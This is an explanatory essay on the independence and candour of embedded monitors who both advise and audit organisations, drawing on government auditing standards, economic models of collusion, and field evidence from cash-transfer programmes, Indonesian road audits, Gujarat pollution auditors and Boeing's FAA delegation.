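# Embedded monitors who advise the organisations they audit: keeping them candid and independent

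## What embedded monitors do and what independence means

An embedded monitor oversees an organisation while working inside it. Regulators keep monitors in banks and nuclear plants, donors place them in aid programmes, and similar posts are appearing inside companies that develop artificial intelligence. The monitor usually has two jobs. During the work, the monitor warns the implementer (the people who run the programme, plant, bank or AI project) about faults they can still correct. Later, the monitor reports on the same work to outsiders.

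Suppose a ministry is about to send $20 a month to each of 40,000 poor households, and the donor funding the programme has placed a monitor in the programme office. In her third week, she checks the beneficiary list against identity numbers and finds 600 households that seem to appear twice. The first payment goes out in week six. She could tell the clerk who compiled the list, who would probably fix it by Friday, or she could tell the programme manager or the donor. She could also correct the list herself, since she already has the file open. Or she could say nothing until her report, by which time the programme would have overpaid by up to $144,000 over a year.

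Each choice has a drawback. If the monitor tells the manager first, the manager may fix the list and then ask, not unreasonably, why a fault that did no harm belongs in the final report. If she tells the donor first, the clerk may be slower to hand over the next raw file. If she cleans the list herself, she will be judging her own work when she later assesses it.

### Three kinds of embedded monitor

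The monitor in this case works for the donor. Had the ministry employed her, she would probably have belonged to its internal audit function, a unit that examines an organisation's controls from inside and reports to the board rather than to management. Some internal audit units report to management instead. *Government Auditing Standards*, published by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, sets the rules for American government auditors and describes internal auditors as working for the management of the organisation they examine. GAO accepts them as independent only for reports that stay inside the organisation, and only under certain conditions, such as that the head of audit sits outside the line management of the unit under audit and has access to the governing body. The same auditors can count as external when they examine another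 organisation, such as a contractor. A ministry's internal auditor could therefore report as an independent external auditor on the company that delivers the cash, but not on the ministry.

Monitors may also work for a regulator or public auditor. Their pay and orders then come from a different part of government than the one they audit, and GAO treats this separation as a safeguard. For example, federal auditors may examine a state programme, or a legislature's auditors may examine an executive agency.

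The remaining kind works for an outside body under contract, as research firms, accountants and the outside evaluators now working inside AI developers do. GAO requires independence from the party responsible for the subject of an examination, but not from the party that requests the examination. In the invented case, the monitor must be independent of the ministry but need not be independent of the donor, although donors also want favourable findings about their programmes.

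### What an insider learns that a later audit misses

Timing is the most obvious gain. The duplicate problem has actually occurred in the Philippines' main cash-transfer scheme, the Pantawid Pamilyang Pilipino Program (4Ps). Rappler reported that the national Commission on Audit found the government had lost 326 million pesos between 2008 and 2016 by paying some families twice. The welfare department admitted to registering 25,410 duplicate families. The largest yearly loss came in 2009, at least seven years before the audit reached it. By then the auditors recommended a blunt remedy, which was to accept no new members until the department had fixed its records.

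Public auditors can work faster than that. In 2020 South Africa's president asked the Auditor-General, Kimi Makwetu, to audit the country's Covid-19 relief while the government was still spending it. AFROSAI-E's *SAI South Africa publishes special report on governments’ Covid-19 spending* says the audit covered 16 initiatives, 147.4 billion rand, and all expenditure up to 31 July 2020. In September Makwetu reported that the money had "landed in a weak control environment", according to the Auditor-General of South Africa's *Auditor-general says the multi-billion rand Covid-19 relief package landed in an environment* (2020). Medical Brief noted that the red flags in the unemployment-fund scheme included duplicate payments and payments to dead people.

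However, an early warning gives the implementer a chance to act but does not guarantee that the problem will be fixed. By March 2021, the auditors were telling legislators that about 67,000 payments of another relief grant needed investigation, according to the Parliament of South Africa (2021). More than three years later, *SASSA recovers R150-million in ineligible grants payments* (Damons, 2024) reported that the social security agency had recovered nearly 150 million rand and that ineligible people were still receiving the grant.

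Context matters because records flagged as duplicates may be legitimate. When the Philippine welfare department followed up one later set of suspected duplicates, it checked 316 households and confirmed 186 of them, or about 59% (DSWD, 2023). The department was checking its own records, so the figure deserves some caution, but it is plausible that many flags were mistaken, since families split up or move and cousins share names. The department also kept 36,142 of the 83,107 suspected duplicates it had marked as resolved by July 2021 in the programme, according to Manila Bulletin's *'Duplicates and inconsistencies' in DSWD’s 4Ps database cost gov’t P335-M loss* (2022), though some of those may be the rightful half of a pair. An insider can ask colleagues about a flagged case, whereas an auditor who arrives years later has little more than the matching records.

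Without that step, a flag easily becomes an accusation. Makwetu said that around 30,000 recipients of the South African grant "require further investigation", but the SABC News story that quoted him opened by stating that more than 30,000 ineligible people had received the money.

An embedded monitor also picks up informal knowledge, such as which district office uploads its list twice because the connection drops, who keeps the unofficial spreadsheet, and which deadline everyone privately expects to miss. Little of this is in the official records. Staff share it with the monitor as they would with a colleague, and they can stop doing so. Makwetu's successor, Tsakani Maluleke, ran another real-time audit in 2022, and in the Auditor-General of South Africa's *First special report on flood relief funding* (2022) she thanked officials for working with her staff during the audit. The thanks were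 a courtesy, but auditors do need that cooperation when they arrive before the paperwork is in order.

Insiders can know about a problem without anyone acting on it. In the Philippines in 2021, the suspected duplicates still awaiting field checks included 15,202 households whose grants should have been on hold. These households had received 1.05 billion pesos since 2017, and the department itself had the list of suspected duplicates.

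### Audit, advice, early warning and candour

An audit is an examination whose conclusion others rely on because the examiner has no stake in it. Advice is help that the implementer can use to improve the work or refuse. An early warning is notice of a fault, given to the implementer before any formal report, while the fault can still be corrected. The monitor is giving an early warning when she tells the manager that 600 households appear twice, and advice when she goes on to recommend a particular matching program and a new registration form.

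Warning early is compatible with auditing, at least in GAO's view. Its *Examination Engagements*, guidance for one type of audit work, notes that early communication may be important when a matter is significant and urgent, because management can then act promptly and prevent a repeat. So the monitor can raise a problem in week three and still report honestly at the end of the year. If the manager ignores her, she can escalate by taking the unresolved warning to someone with more authority, inside the ministry or outside it.

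Candour means reporting findings, including unwelcome ones, to everyone entitled to know them. GAO expects auditors to be "honest, candid, and constructive" with the audited organisation, those who govern it and whoever commissioned the work. For the monitor, these are the manager, the ministry's leadership and the donor. A monitor who is frank with the manager in private but vague in the report to the donor has been candid only with the manager. Confidentiality law still applies, and GAO does not accept improper disclosure to third parties, so candour does not justify giving the list to a newspaper.

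Independence has two parts. Independence of mind means reaching a conclusion without being swayed by interest, pressure or loyalty. Independence in appearance means having no ties that would make an informed outsider doubt the conclusion. GAO and the international ethics code for accountants both use this distinction. The standards board IESBA writes the code, and the accountancy body ACCA reprints it in *The Chartered Certified Accountants’ Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026). GAO's text and the code both rely on a hypothetical "reasonable and informed third party" who knows the relevant facts and decides whether the auditor's judgement can be trusted.

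A monitor can have one part of independence without the other. She may be fair-minded but married to the programme manager, or have no ties to anyone in the organisation but be too afraid of losing the contract to write down what she saw. Under GAO's standards, either failure is enough to make a threat unacceptable, so the fair-minded spouse cannot fix the problem by doing excellent work.

### Threats to independence

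Nobody can observe a state of mind directly, so auditors look for threats, meaning circumstances that tend to bias it. GAO sorts these threats into seven categories, and the international code uses five. Neither text automatically binds a donor's monitoring staff, but the categories help show where an embedded post is weak. GAO's current edition, *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024), applies to performance audits that begin on or after 15 December 2025, and its major changes concern how audit offices manage quality.

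Self-interest is the risk that a financial or other interest sways the auditor. GAO's *Updating Government Auditing Standards* gives the example that someone enrolled in a federal loan programme should not audit that programme. The monitor in the cash-transfer office is more likely to be tempted by a job. GAO counts employment negotiations with the audited organisation as a threat, and the ministry is an obvious next employer for someone who has spent a year learning its systems.

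The self-review threat is the risk that auditors go easy on something they helped to design. A clear example is the monitor who removes the 600 duplicates herself and then certifies the list. GAO ties this threat to services outside the audit, such as building the system that the auditor later examines. The international code defines it more broadly, to include any earlier judgement or activity, by the accountant or a colleague in the same organisation, that the accountant now relies on.

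Management participation is a closely related problem, but it arises from taking over the implementer's decisions. A monitor who approves each month's payment run has become part of management, whatever her job title. GAO's examples include authorising an organisation's transactions and preparing management's plan to correct the faults that the audit found. GAO usually accepts informal advice given during an audit, and it has detailed rules on when such advice stops being acceptable.

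The familiarity threat is the risk that long or close contact makes auditors too trusting. In the international code, the accountant becomes "too sympathetic to their interests or too accepting of their work". Suppose the monitor eats lunch with the clerk and knows that he gave up two weekends to finish the list. When he tells her that he has removed the duplicates, she takes his word for it. She has no bad motive and has broken no rule about gifts or relatives. Embedding creates this threat almost by design, because the closeness that gives the monitor informal knowledge can also make her too trusting.

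Undue influence comes from outside the audit team. The programme manager might limit the monitor's checks to one well-run district, or ask the donor for a different monitor after reading a harsh draft. GAO also includes the power to overrule auditors on the content of their report, which is a form of editorial control. The international code instead has an intimidation threat, which covers perceived as well as actual pressure on the accountant. A monitor can feel that pressure without anyone threatening her if the last monitor to criticise the programme did not have her contract renewed.

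Reporting lines create a structural threat to independence. If the ministry places its audit unit under the director of payments, the unit examines its own boss, which is a problem however honest its members are.

GAO's seventh category is bias, which would cover a monitor so convinced that cash transfers work that she explains away signs of trouble. The international code lists an advocacy threat, for accountants who promote a client's position until they lose their objectivity. This would cover a monitor who tours donor conferences praising the programme.

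GAO asks auditors to weigh threats to their independence together as well as singly, because the threats add up. An embedded monitor may have a familiarity threat, a possible job offer and a history of helpful suggestions all at once. The standards do not bar such a monitor from auditing, but they require auditors to reduce threats to an acceptable level, for instance by having another audit organisation repeat part of the work. If no safeguard is enough, the auditors should normally refuse the work or stop. As an exception, if a law forces them into a conflicting role, such as a voting seat on the board of the organisation they audit, they may carry on but must disclose the impairment in their report.

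### What cooperation may cost

*Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite, online edition 2018) argues that the features of regulatory encounters that help cooperation develop often also encourage corruption and capture, in which regulators come to serve those they regulate. The usual remedies are to limit officials' discretion, have each agency oversee several industries instead of one, and rotate its staff, but these also inhibit cooperation. Ayres and Braithwaite propose giving public interest groups power in the regulatory process instead. Their argument rests partly on game theory, so it gives a reason to expect the trade-off but doesn't measure how large it is in a given ministry or bank.

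An embedded monitor gets information by cooperating with the organisation she audits, but in doing so she may lose either her willingness to report it or her credibility when she does. If she is no longer willing, she won't tell the donor about the 600 duplicates. A monitor who has lost only her credibility will report them, but the donor will have to wonder what other problems she left out because she had helped to fix them.

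## Deciding whether the same staff should advise and audit

The donor funding the cash-transfer programme could hire one monitor to advise and audit, or an adviser and an auditor who work separately. The choice depends largely on whether the programme manager will disclose faults that only he knows about. If he tells the monitor about a fault, she can help him fix it, but she can also include it in her report. If he keeps quiet, he loses her help, but the fault may stay out of the report.

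The monitor also has reasons to hold back information, since she depends on the manager's cooperation. Economists have modelled these two problems separately. In one model, a lenient overseer does better because people tell her more. In the other, an overseer who gets on well with the people she oversees stops telling her superiors what she learns.

### Why a friendlier overseer can learn more

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models a company's board of directors, which has the same double role. The board advises the chief executive and monitors him for the shareholders, and it relies on him for much of what it knows.

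The shareholders first decide how independent the board will be, and a more independent board monitors harder. The chief executive then decides how much of his private information to share. Sharing it gets him better advice, but a well-informed board also monitors him more intensively and may overrule him. He shares with a friendly board because this risk is small, but he may decide that a tougher board's advice isn't worth the scrutiny. Shareholders who foresee this can do better by choosing a friendlier board, giving up some monitoring in exchange for a better-informed board.

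Adams and Ferreira claim only that a friendly board can be the better choice. The case for friendliness weakens if the advice is worth little, or if the overseer can find things out without the chief executive's help. An embedded monitor can find some things out for herself, because she has a desk in the programme office and can open the beneficiary list.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the manager might hide a fault. Suppose he gains 10 from getting help with a fault and loses 30 if a fault is reported against him. The monitor reports half of the faults he discloses, and discovers and reports one in ten of those he hides. Disclosing a fault therefore leaves him with 10 − (0.5 × 30) = −5 on average, while hiding it leaves him with −(0.1 × 30) = −3, so he hides it.

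The monitor could change his mind by leaving more of his disclosures out of the report. If she reported only 40% of them, disclosing a fault would leave him with −2 and he would tell her. This is the friendly solution, but it makes her less candid. She could also get him to disclose by discovering more of the faults he hides. If she discovered two in ten, hiding a fault would leave him with −6.

She could also report every fault but record which ones the manager raised and fixed himself. If the donor treats those leniently, so that the manager loses less than 13 for each, he still does better by speaking up. The donor's leniency can then provide some of the encouragement to speak up that Adams and Ferreira attribute to friendliness, without the monitor leaving anything out.

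Evidence from real boards is hard to interpret because a board's make-up and its actions depend on each other, as Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach point out in a survey of research on boards. Many studies therefore reflect how companies choose their directors as well as what the directors achieve. A donor who compared friendly monitors with strict ones would have the same difficulty, since donors may well send their strictest monitors to programmes they already distrust.

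### When overseer and overseen make a deal

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985 working paper, published as an article in 1986) models what happens when a supervisor can collude with the person being supervised. A principal, such as the donor, wants to know how an agent, such as the programme manager, is performing. The principal can't observe this directly, so it hires a supervisor, who only sometimes obtains evidence. The supervisor can hide evidence but can't forge it.

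The supervisor has a reason to hide evidence when it would hurt the agent. The principal doesn't know whether the evidence exists, so she can plausibly report that she found nothing. If exposure would leave the agent 30 worse off, he will give up to 30 for her silence, and she gains from anything he gives her. He could offer money, a good reference, the prospect of a job at the ministry, or simply a year in friendly company.

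The principal can prevent the deal by making an unwelcome report worth at least 30 to the supervisor. Alternatively, the principal can make exposure less damaging to the agent, who then has less reason to buy silence, for example by being lenient towards faults that the manager raises himself. Both remedies have drawbacks, because rewards for the supervisor come out of the budget and an agent with little to lose from a bad report may not try very hard. Tirole concluded that such coalitions may considerably reduce both supervisors' effort and communication within an organisation.

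Collusion can also begin before the supervisor has found anything. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended Tirole's model to agents who pay the supervisor to stop looking. They show that the principal can ignore this form of collusion when supervision is likely to produce information with little effort. Embedded monitors usually need little effort, since much of the information reaches them whether they look for it or not. The bigger danger is probably that they leave out what they already know.

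The two models conflict less than they appear to, because Adams and Ferreira consider what the manager tells the overseer, while Tirole considers what the overseer tells the principal. A friendly monitor might hear of 70 faults and report 20, while a more distant one hears of 30 and reports them all. The programme may run better with the friendly monitor even though the donor learns more from the distant one. A donor who judges a monitor only by how much she seems to know could easily choose the wrong one.

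### A worked example with 100 faults

Suppose a programme develops 100 faults in a year. Each costs $2,000 if someone fixes it early and $12,000 if it is left until the final audit. Staff are guarded with a separate auditor, who learns of 30 faults in time for an early fix, so the total cost is (30 × $2,000) + (70 × $12,000) = $900,000. A monitor who both advises and audits learns of 70 in time, which reduces the total to (70 × $2,000) + (30 × $12,000) = $500,000.

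Staff may become more careless or dishonest when their auditor also helps them. But the average fault costs only 5 under the combined post, so the number of faults would have to rise by more than 80%, to above 180, before the combined post cost more than the separate auditor.

That margin depends heavily on the monitor hearing of 70% of the faults. The table shows how quickly it shrinks if she hears of fewer. The last column assumes she still hears of the same share as the number of faults rises.

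| Faults the combined post learns of early, out of 100 | Total cost | Number of faults above which the combined post costs more than the separate auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 500 | 180 |
| 50 | 700 | about 129 |
| 40 | 800 | about 113 |
| 30 | 900 | 100 |

The combined post's advantage also depends on how much more a fault costs to fix late than early. If a fault left until the final audit cost 4 instead of 12, the separate auditor's total would be 340 and the combined post's 260, and a rise of about 31% in the number of faults would cancel the saving. Money paid to the wrong family is hard to recover, as South Africa's social security agency found, so a cash-transfer programme gains a lot from early correction. By contrast, a missing signature on a form may cost no more to fix in December than in March.

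The example counts all faults equally, but the manager chooses which ones to mention. He is more likely to mention a spreadsheet that double-counts a district than a cousin on the payroll. If the 30 faults that the combined post misses are the serious ones, 70% is too high a measure of how much the monitor knows.

Most importantly, the sum leaves out the value of a conclusion that outsiders can trust. The donor uses the report to decide at the end of the year whether to renew the programme, and legislators or other donors may want to rely on it too. In the combined post, the person who writes the report has also helped to fix 70 of the faults it covers. Readers may discount an accurate report, or believe an inaccurate one and keep funding a programme that should have stopped.

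In the example, the combined post saves 400, which gives a rough limit on what this trust should cost. If a credible separate audit costs less than that, the donor would do better to pay for one and keep the monitor purely as an adviser, provided that the manager stays as open with her as before. He may not if he suspects that she talks to the auditors.

### What audits deterred in Indonesian villages

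*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) gives some idea of how much deterrence a donor would lose by giving up a separate audit. It reports a randomised experiment in 608 villages in East and Central Java, each about to surface a dirt road with money from a national development programme, typically around $8,800. The government's audit agency, BPKP, normally examined about 4% of such projects. Olken randomly selected some villages to be told, before construction began, that BPKP would certainly audit their project and present its findings at an open village meeting.

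He measured the result independently of the auditors. After construction, his own engineers dug ten core samples from each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. His team surveyed local prices and asked workers about their wages to estimate the road's cost, which he compared with what the village claimed to have spent. Some material is lost even without theft, such as sand that blows off trucks, so he also had four short test roads built to measure those losses.

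About 28% of reported spending on the main road items was missing in villages without the promised audit, compared with about 19% in villages with it. The estimated effect varies with the statistical method, and in one version the effect on road spending is under five percentage points and not statistically significant. Olken settled on a reduction of about eight points after considering all the versions, and judged in the working paper that this was more than enough to make the audits cost-effective.

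BPKP audited some villages during construction as well as afterwards, and officials there could propose corrective action at the public meeting. Olken found no significant difference between these villages and those that BPKP audited only after construction. He took this as a sign that the threat of an audit, rather than corrections by the auditors, had reduced the losses. He published no figures for this comparison, and a two-day visit is a weak test of what an adviser could do by working alongside staff for several months. Still, the result counts against the idea that an auditor has to arrive early to make a difference.

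The experiment concerned theft more than honest error. Olken checked whether the audits had led villages to use better builders by looking at inexpensive features of the road, such as its grade and how well it was compacted. Allowing for these did not change the result. An official who has billed the programme for rocks he never bought won't ask an adviser for help. The friendly-boards argument therefore has little relevance to such faults, which are better addressed by an audit that staff can't avoid.

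Olken's figures provide a rough check on the 100-fault example. Losses were about 44% higher without the promised audit than with it. If a combined post deterred no more than the usual 4% chance of an audit, and faults rose in the same proportion, the programme would have about 144 faults instead of 100. The combined post would then cost about 720 if the monitor heard of about 70% of them early, which is still less than 900. If she heard of only half early, it would cost about 1,010. The comparison is loose because Olken measured money and the example counts faults, but it suggests that deterrence could determine which arrangement is better whenever staff are only moderately open with the monitor.

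Audits also miss things. About a fifth of spending was still missing in the villages that knew an audit was coming. BPKP reported some problem in 90% of the villages it audited, but most were procedural. In half of the villages, for instance, the daily expenditure ledger did not follow the rules. Such findings rarely prove theft. The villages facing audits also gave more project jobs to relatives of the officials in charge, and BPKP did not examine this hiring. Someone who spent every week at the site might have noticed it.

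Tirole's worry also applies to outside auditors, since officials can bribe them. Olken therefore compared the auditors' scores with his engineers' data and found that villages with better administrative scores had less money missing, so the auditors were not completely corrupt. But they came from outside the village, so their honesty is weak evidence that a monitor who stays for a year would be honest too.

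The audits seem to have had the most effect on village heads who faced re-election within two years. Olken's estimates imply that missing spending in their villages would fall to about 6%. Village officials were rarely prosecuted, so a large part of the threat was losing an election or being shamed at a public meeting. This illustrates the value missing from the 100-fault example. An audit deters people partly because outsiders believe its findings and can act on them, so a report that outsiders discount would probably deter less.

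### Accounting firms that also sell advice

Accounting firms have faced a commercial version of the same conflict, because they have long sold other services to the companies they audit. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*, the US Congress first considered limiting these services in the 1970s. Regulators later made companies disclose what they paid their auditors for each kind of work, which let researchers test whether the advice was associated with weaker audits.

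Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, looked for signs that companies were using the freedom in accounting rules to adjust their reported profits. One sign was a profit very close to expectations. Another was large discretionary accruals, which are adjustments to profit that don't match cash coming in or going out and that managers have some freedom to choose. Both signs were more common in companies that paid their auditors more for services other than the audit.

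Companies that paid higher fees for the audit itself showed fewer signs of earnings management. This complicates the idea that auditors simply go easy on whoever pays them most. A larger audit fee may pay for more checking, while a larger advisory fee may give the auditor a relationship to protect.

Johnson, Nelson and Frankel (2002) reported an earlier version of the research, based on company filings from February to June 2001. They considered the results consistent with the argument that selling other services strengthens an auditor's economic bond with the client, but they also reported that buying these services was not associated with meeting some other earnings targets. Companies with unexpectedly high non-audit fees tended to do worse on the stock market when they disclosed them. Frankel and colleagues call the effect small, and MIT Sloan Management Review reports that the researchers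 saw "modest evidence" of investors wanting compensation for a riskier audit.

These associations may not be causal, because the companies chose how much advice to buy. A company going through a complicated merger might need more consulting and also have unusual accruals, whoever audits it. Earnings management is also only one sign of a weak audit. An auditor who tolerates accruals that make earnings look better might still warn shareholders that a client is about to fail, so a study of those warnings could reach a different conclusion.

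In 2002, before the evidence was conclusive, Congress banned accounting firms from selling most consulting services to the public companies they audit. The firms can still advise companies they don't audit, so the law separates the two roles for each client but leaves both in the same profession.

How far this applies to an embedded monitor depends on how she and her employer make money. A donor's employee who advises a ministry for free has no advisory fee to protect, although the self-review threat remains. A research firm that monitors a programme while hoping to sell the ministry a new payment system is much closer to the accountants' position.

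### Three arrangements

A donor, regulator or company board can have the same staff advise and audit, have two separate teams do these jobs at the same time, or have one team advise first and different people audit later.

A combined post makes most sense when the faults are mainly honest mistakes, late correction is expensive, and the readers of the report want to manage the programme rather than certify it. The cash-transfer programme fits this description in its first months, when the most likely faults are duplicates and wrong account numbers. The monitor should tell the manager at the start what she will report and to whom. If he learns this only from her first report, he is unlikely to confide in her again. The donor also needs a way to check whether she is still reporting what she sees, such as back-checks, in which someone else repeats a sample of her inspections. Even then, outsiders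 have good reason to treat her conclusion as management information.

When the teams are separate, an adviser works alongside the manager while an auditor with a different boss examines the programme. Some countries split company boards in a similar way, and Adams and Ferreira compare these dual boards with single ones. The hardest question is what the adviser may tell the auditor. The manager will treat her as a second auditor and stop confiding in her if she passes on everything. But if she passes on nothing, the auditor has to rediscover every fault, and she may end up keeping quiet about theft. A workable compromise is for her to keep ordinary mistakes confidential once the manager has fixed them, but to report suspected theft, serious danger and anything he refuses to correct. Everyone should know this rule before the work starts. The auditor must remain free to look at the same records,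 or the manager could hide a fault from the audit by confessing it to the adviser.

Two teams cost more than one, which may rule them out for a small programme. Each team may also be less vigilant because the other is watching. In a separate part of his experiment, Olken encouraged villagers to attend the meetings where officials accounted for the money, but on average this did little to reduce missing spending. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, re-examined the experiment and found that the encouragement had a large effect in villages without an audit but none in villages with one. They argue that a credible audit from above can discourage people from doing their own monitoring. It may discourage paid advisers less than unpaid villagers, but a donor who funds two teams should not assume that their effects will add up.

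In the remaining arrangement, an adviser helps the manager while there is still time to change the programme, then leaves. People who had no part in the advice carry out the audit later. They should come from a different organisation, since the accountants' ethics code extends the self-review threat to colleagues' earlier work. The donor announces the audit at the start. Olken's results suggest that this announcement may provide much of the deterrence even if no auditor appears until the work is finished, so the adviser can be friendly in the meantime.

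The disadvantage is that the auditor starts without the adviser's informal knowledge. Faults that appear after the adviser has left may also go uncorrected until the audit. The adviser can reduce the first problem by leaving a dated record of the faults she raised and how the manager responded, which the auditor can test against the original files.

In both arrangements with a separate audit, the auditor can still lose his independence if the ministry chooses and pays him. Researchers tackled this problem in an experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

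## Choosing who employs, pays and can dismiss the monitor

A monitor may hesitate to criticise an organisation that employs, pays or can dismiss her. One organisation often holds all three powers, but a donor or regulator can separate them. In Gujarat, researchers changed who paid a group of pollution auditors, while the auditors continued to work for the same private firms.

### Pay: pollution auditors in Gujarat

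Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to send the state's pollution control board an environmental audit every year. Under the original scheme, each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the plant's pollution and recommended improvements. Like an embedded monitor, the auditor both advised the plant and reported on it, but was not based there.

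The rules limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant and allowed the board to strike off auditors who filed false reports. But auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), which was less than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors were presumably not taking them.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement. The experiment covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that needed an audit from a private firm. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to the new arrangement and left the other 240 under the old one.

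Each plant in the new arrangement had to accept an auditor whom the researchers picked at random. A central pool paid the auditor 45,000 rupees regardless of the findings, while the other plants said they paid about 24,000 on average. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also linked the auditors' pay to their accuracy.

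To score an auditor, they subtracted the back-check reading for each pollutant from his own and divided the result by that pollutant's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its readings vary. They averaged these differences separately for six measures of water pollution and three air pollutants, then took the mean of the two averages. A score of zero meant that the two sets of readings matched on average. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. An auditor with ten plants therefore stood to lose 175,000 rupees, about $3,500, by falling from the top group to the bottom one. A weakness of the formula is that a reading that is too high can cancel out one that is too low.

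The researchers also had the colleges check some plants under the old arrangement, without warning the auditors. The auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in boiler smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% did. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. An invented reading would be most useful in that range, because it would pass the plant without looking suspiciously low.

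Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit under the old arrangement and about 5% under the new one.

Some firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported violations more often at the plants where the pool paid them, so the new arrangement did not simply attract more honest auditors. The estimate is less certain when Duflo and colleagues also allow for each plant's actual pollution, but it is in the same direction. This is useful to donors because they can change how a monitor is paid more easily than they can judge her character.

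About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new arrangement. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The board's penalties probably explain this, because a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half.

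Duflo and colleagues could not tell which of their changes caused the effect, because every plant in the new arrangement received all of them and the sample was too small to test them separately. The changes also depend on one another. Random assignment stops a plant from choosing a lenient auditor, but the plant can still bribe the one it gets unless someone checks the auditor's readings. Back-checks alone would leave auditors with a reason to be lenient, since leniency wins repeat business. A fixed fee that doesn't cover the cost of the work gives auditors a reason to skip it.

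Two comparisons hint at the effects of individual parts of the new arrangement, but neither was randomised, so both are weaker evidence than the main result. Reported pollution at plants in the new arrangement had been falling, but it rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the old arrangement after a back-check at one of those plants. The higher fee was probably not enough by itself, because it rose by only about 21,000 rupees, while honest work cost an auditor roughly 26,000 rupees more than inventing the readings.

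A donor who copied only the central pool would therefore be relying on something the experiment did not test.

In a blog post on the experiment, gulzar05 (2015) objected that the old system was a "very bad, even disingenuous, baseline", since nobody should be surprised that auditors do better when the audited firm no longer picks and pays them. Some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small engineering works. Duflo and colleagues reply, in effect, that the bad baseline is everywhere, because they knew of no market for private audits in which the audited party did not hire the auditor directly. Both points are fair, but a donor who already pays its own monitor starts from a better position than Gujarat did and should expect a smaller gain.

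Gujarat adopted random assignment in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now matches auditors to plants, so neither the auditors nor officials can influence the choice. The plants still pay, but at a fixed rate. India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random, but Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that they do not mention conflicts of interest arising from how auditors are paid. The rules also limit the usefulness of an independent auditor in two ways, both criticised in Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*. A government officer's findings override the auditor's if the officer gives written reasons and a senior official approves, and nobody has to publish the audits.

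Pooled funding would work similarly for the cash-transfer programme, which pays out $9.6 million a year. A 1% levy would raise $96,000 for monitoring. A body outside the ministry would hold the money, choose the monitor and pay her a fee that did not depend on her findings. If several donors contributed, the pool would also protect her from a single donor who wanted good news about its own programme. The same question of independence arises when an AI developer pays its outside evaluators.

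The most visible drawback is the cost. In Gujarat the fee nearly doubled, and Duflo and colleagues put the total cost, including back-checks and pollution control, at about $1,300 per plant. They estimated the benefits at $7,300 but called the figures far from definitive. The programme also can't choose its monitor, and a random draw might send someone who has never seen a payment system. An embedded monitor needs months to learn a programme, so a new draw every year would waste much of what she had learned. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need this kind of start-up time. Whoever runs the pool now pays the monitor, and someone has to check that they don't favour monitors who cause no trouble.

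### Employment: Boeing's certification staff

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows some companies to carry out certification work on its behalf, under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Boeing has an ODA unit, which the FAA (2026) describes as "an independent group within the company that represents the FAA". Its members certify inspections, repairs and other factory tasks for the regulator, but they are Boeing employees. According to ArcaMax, the scheme exists because the FAA has limited staff and resources.

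A unit member therefore answers to the FAA for his decisions but depends on Boeing for his salary and career. The conflict is sharpest over airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a finished aircraft is safe to operate and must be issued before delivery. If he refuses to sign one, he does what the regulator wants but delays his employer's sale.

The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. In 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. According to a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee, one of the Act's goals was for the FAA to take back critical safety decisions it had delegated.

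The same letter refers to "continued reports of undue pressure" on unit members, citing the transport department's inspector general, a committee report based on whistleblower accounts, and an expert panel that the act had set up. The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone, and the FAA agreed with all of them, according to FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). The reports of pressure suggest that the law left the underlying problem in place, since Boeing still employed the people certifying its work, though they do not show that anyone gave in and passed an unsafe aircraft.

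The FAA has since restored much of the authority it took from Boeing. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's overall authorization for three years. Gill (2025), in *Boeing Gets 3-Year Extension From FAA To Perform Specific Safety Checks In-House*, reports that the agency considered, among other things, whether Boeing had safeguards against interference with unit members. From 29 September 2025, Boeing could again issue airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternate weeks. The inspector general had urged the FAA to set measurable criteria before returning this power, and the FAA had agreed to set them by 30 September, a day after the partial return took effect.

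In July 2026 the FAA restored Boeing's power to issue certificates for all aircraft of both types. It said its findings on production quality over eight months had been comparable whether Boeing or FAA staff issued the certificates.

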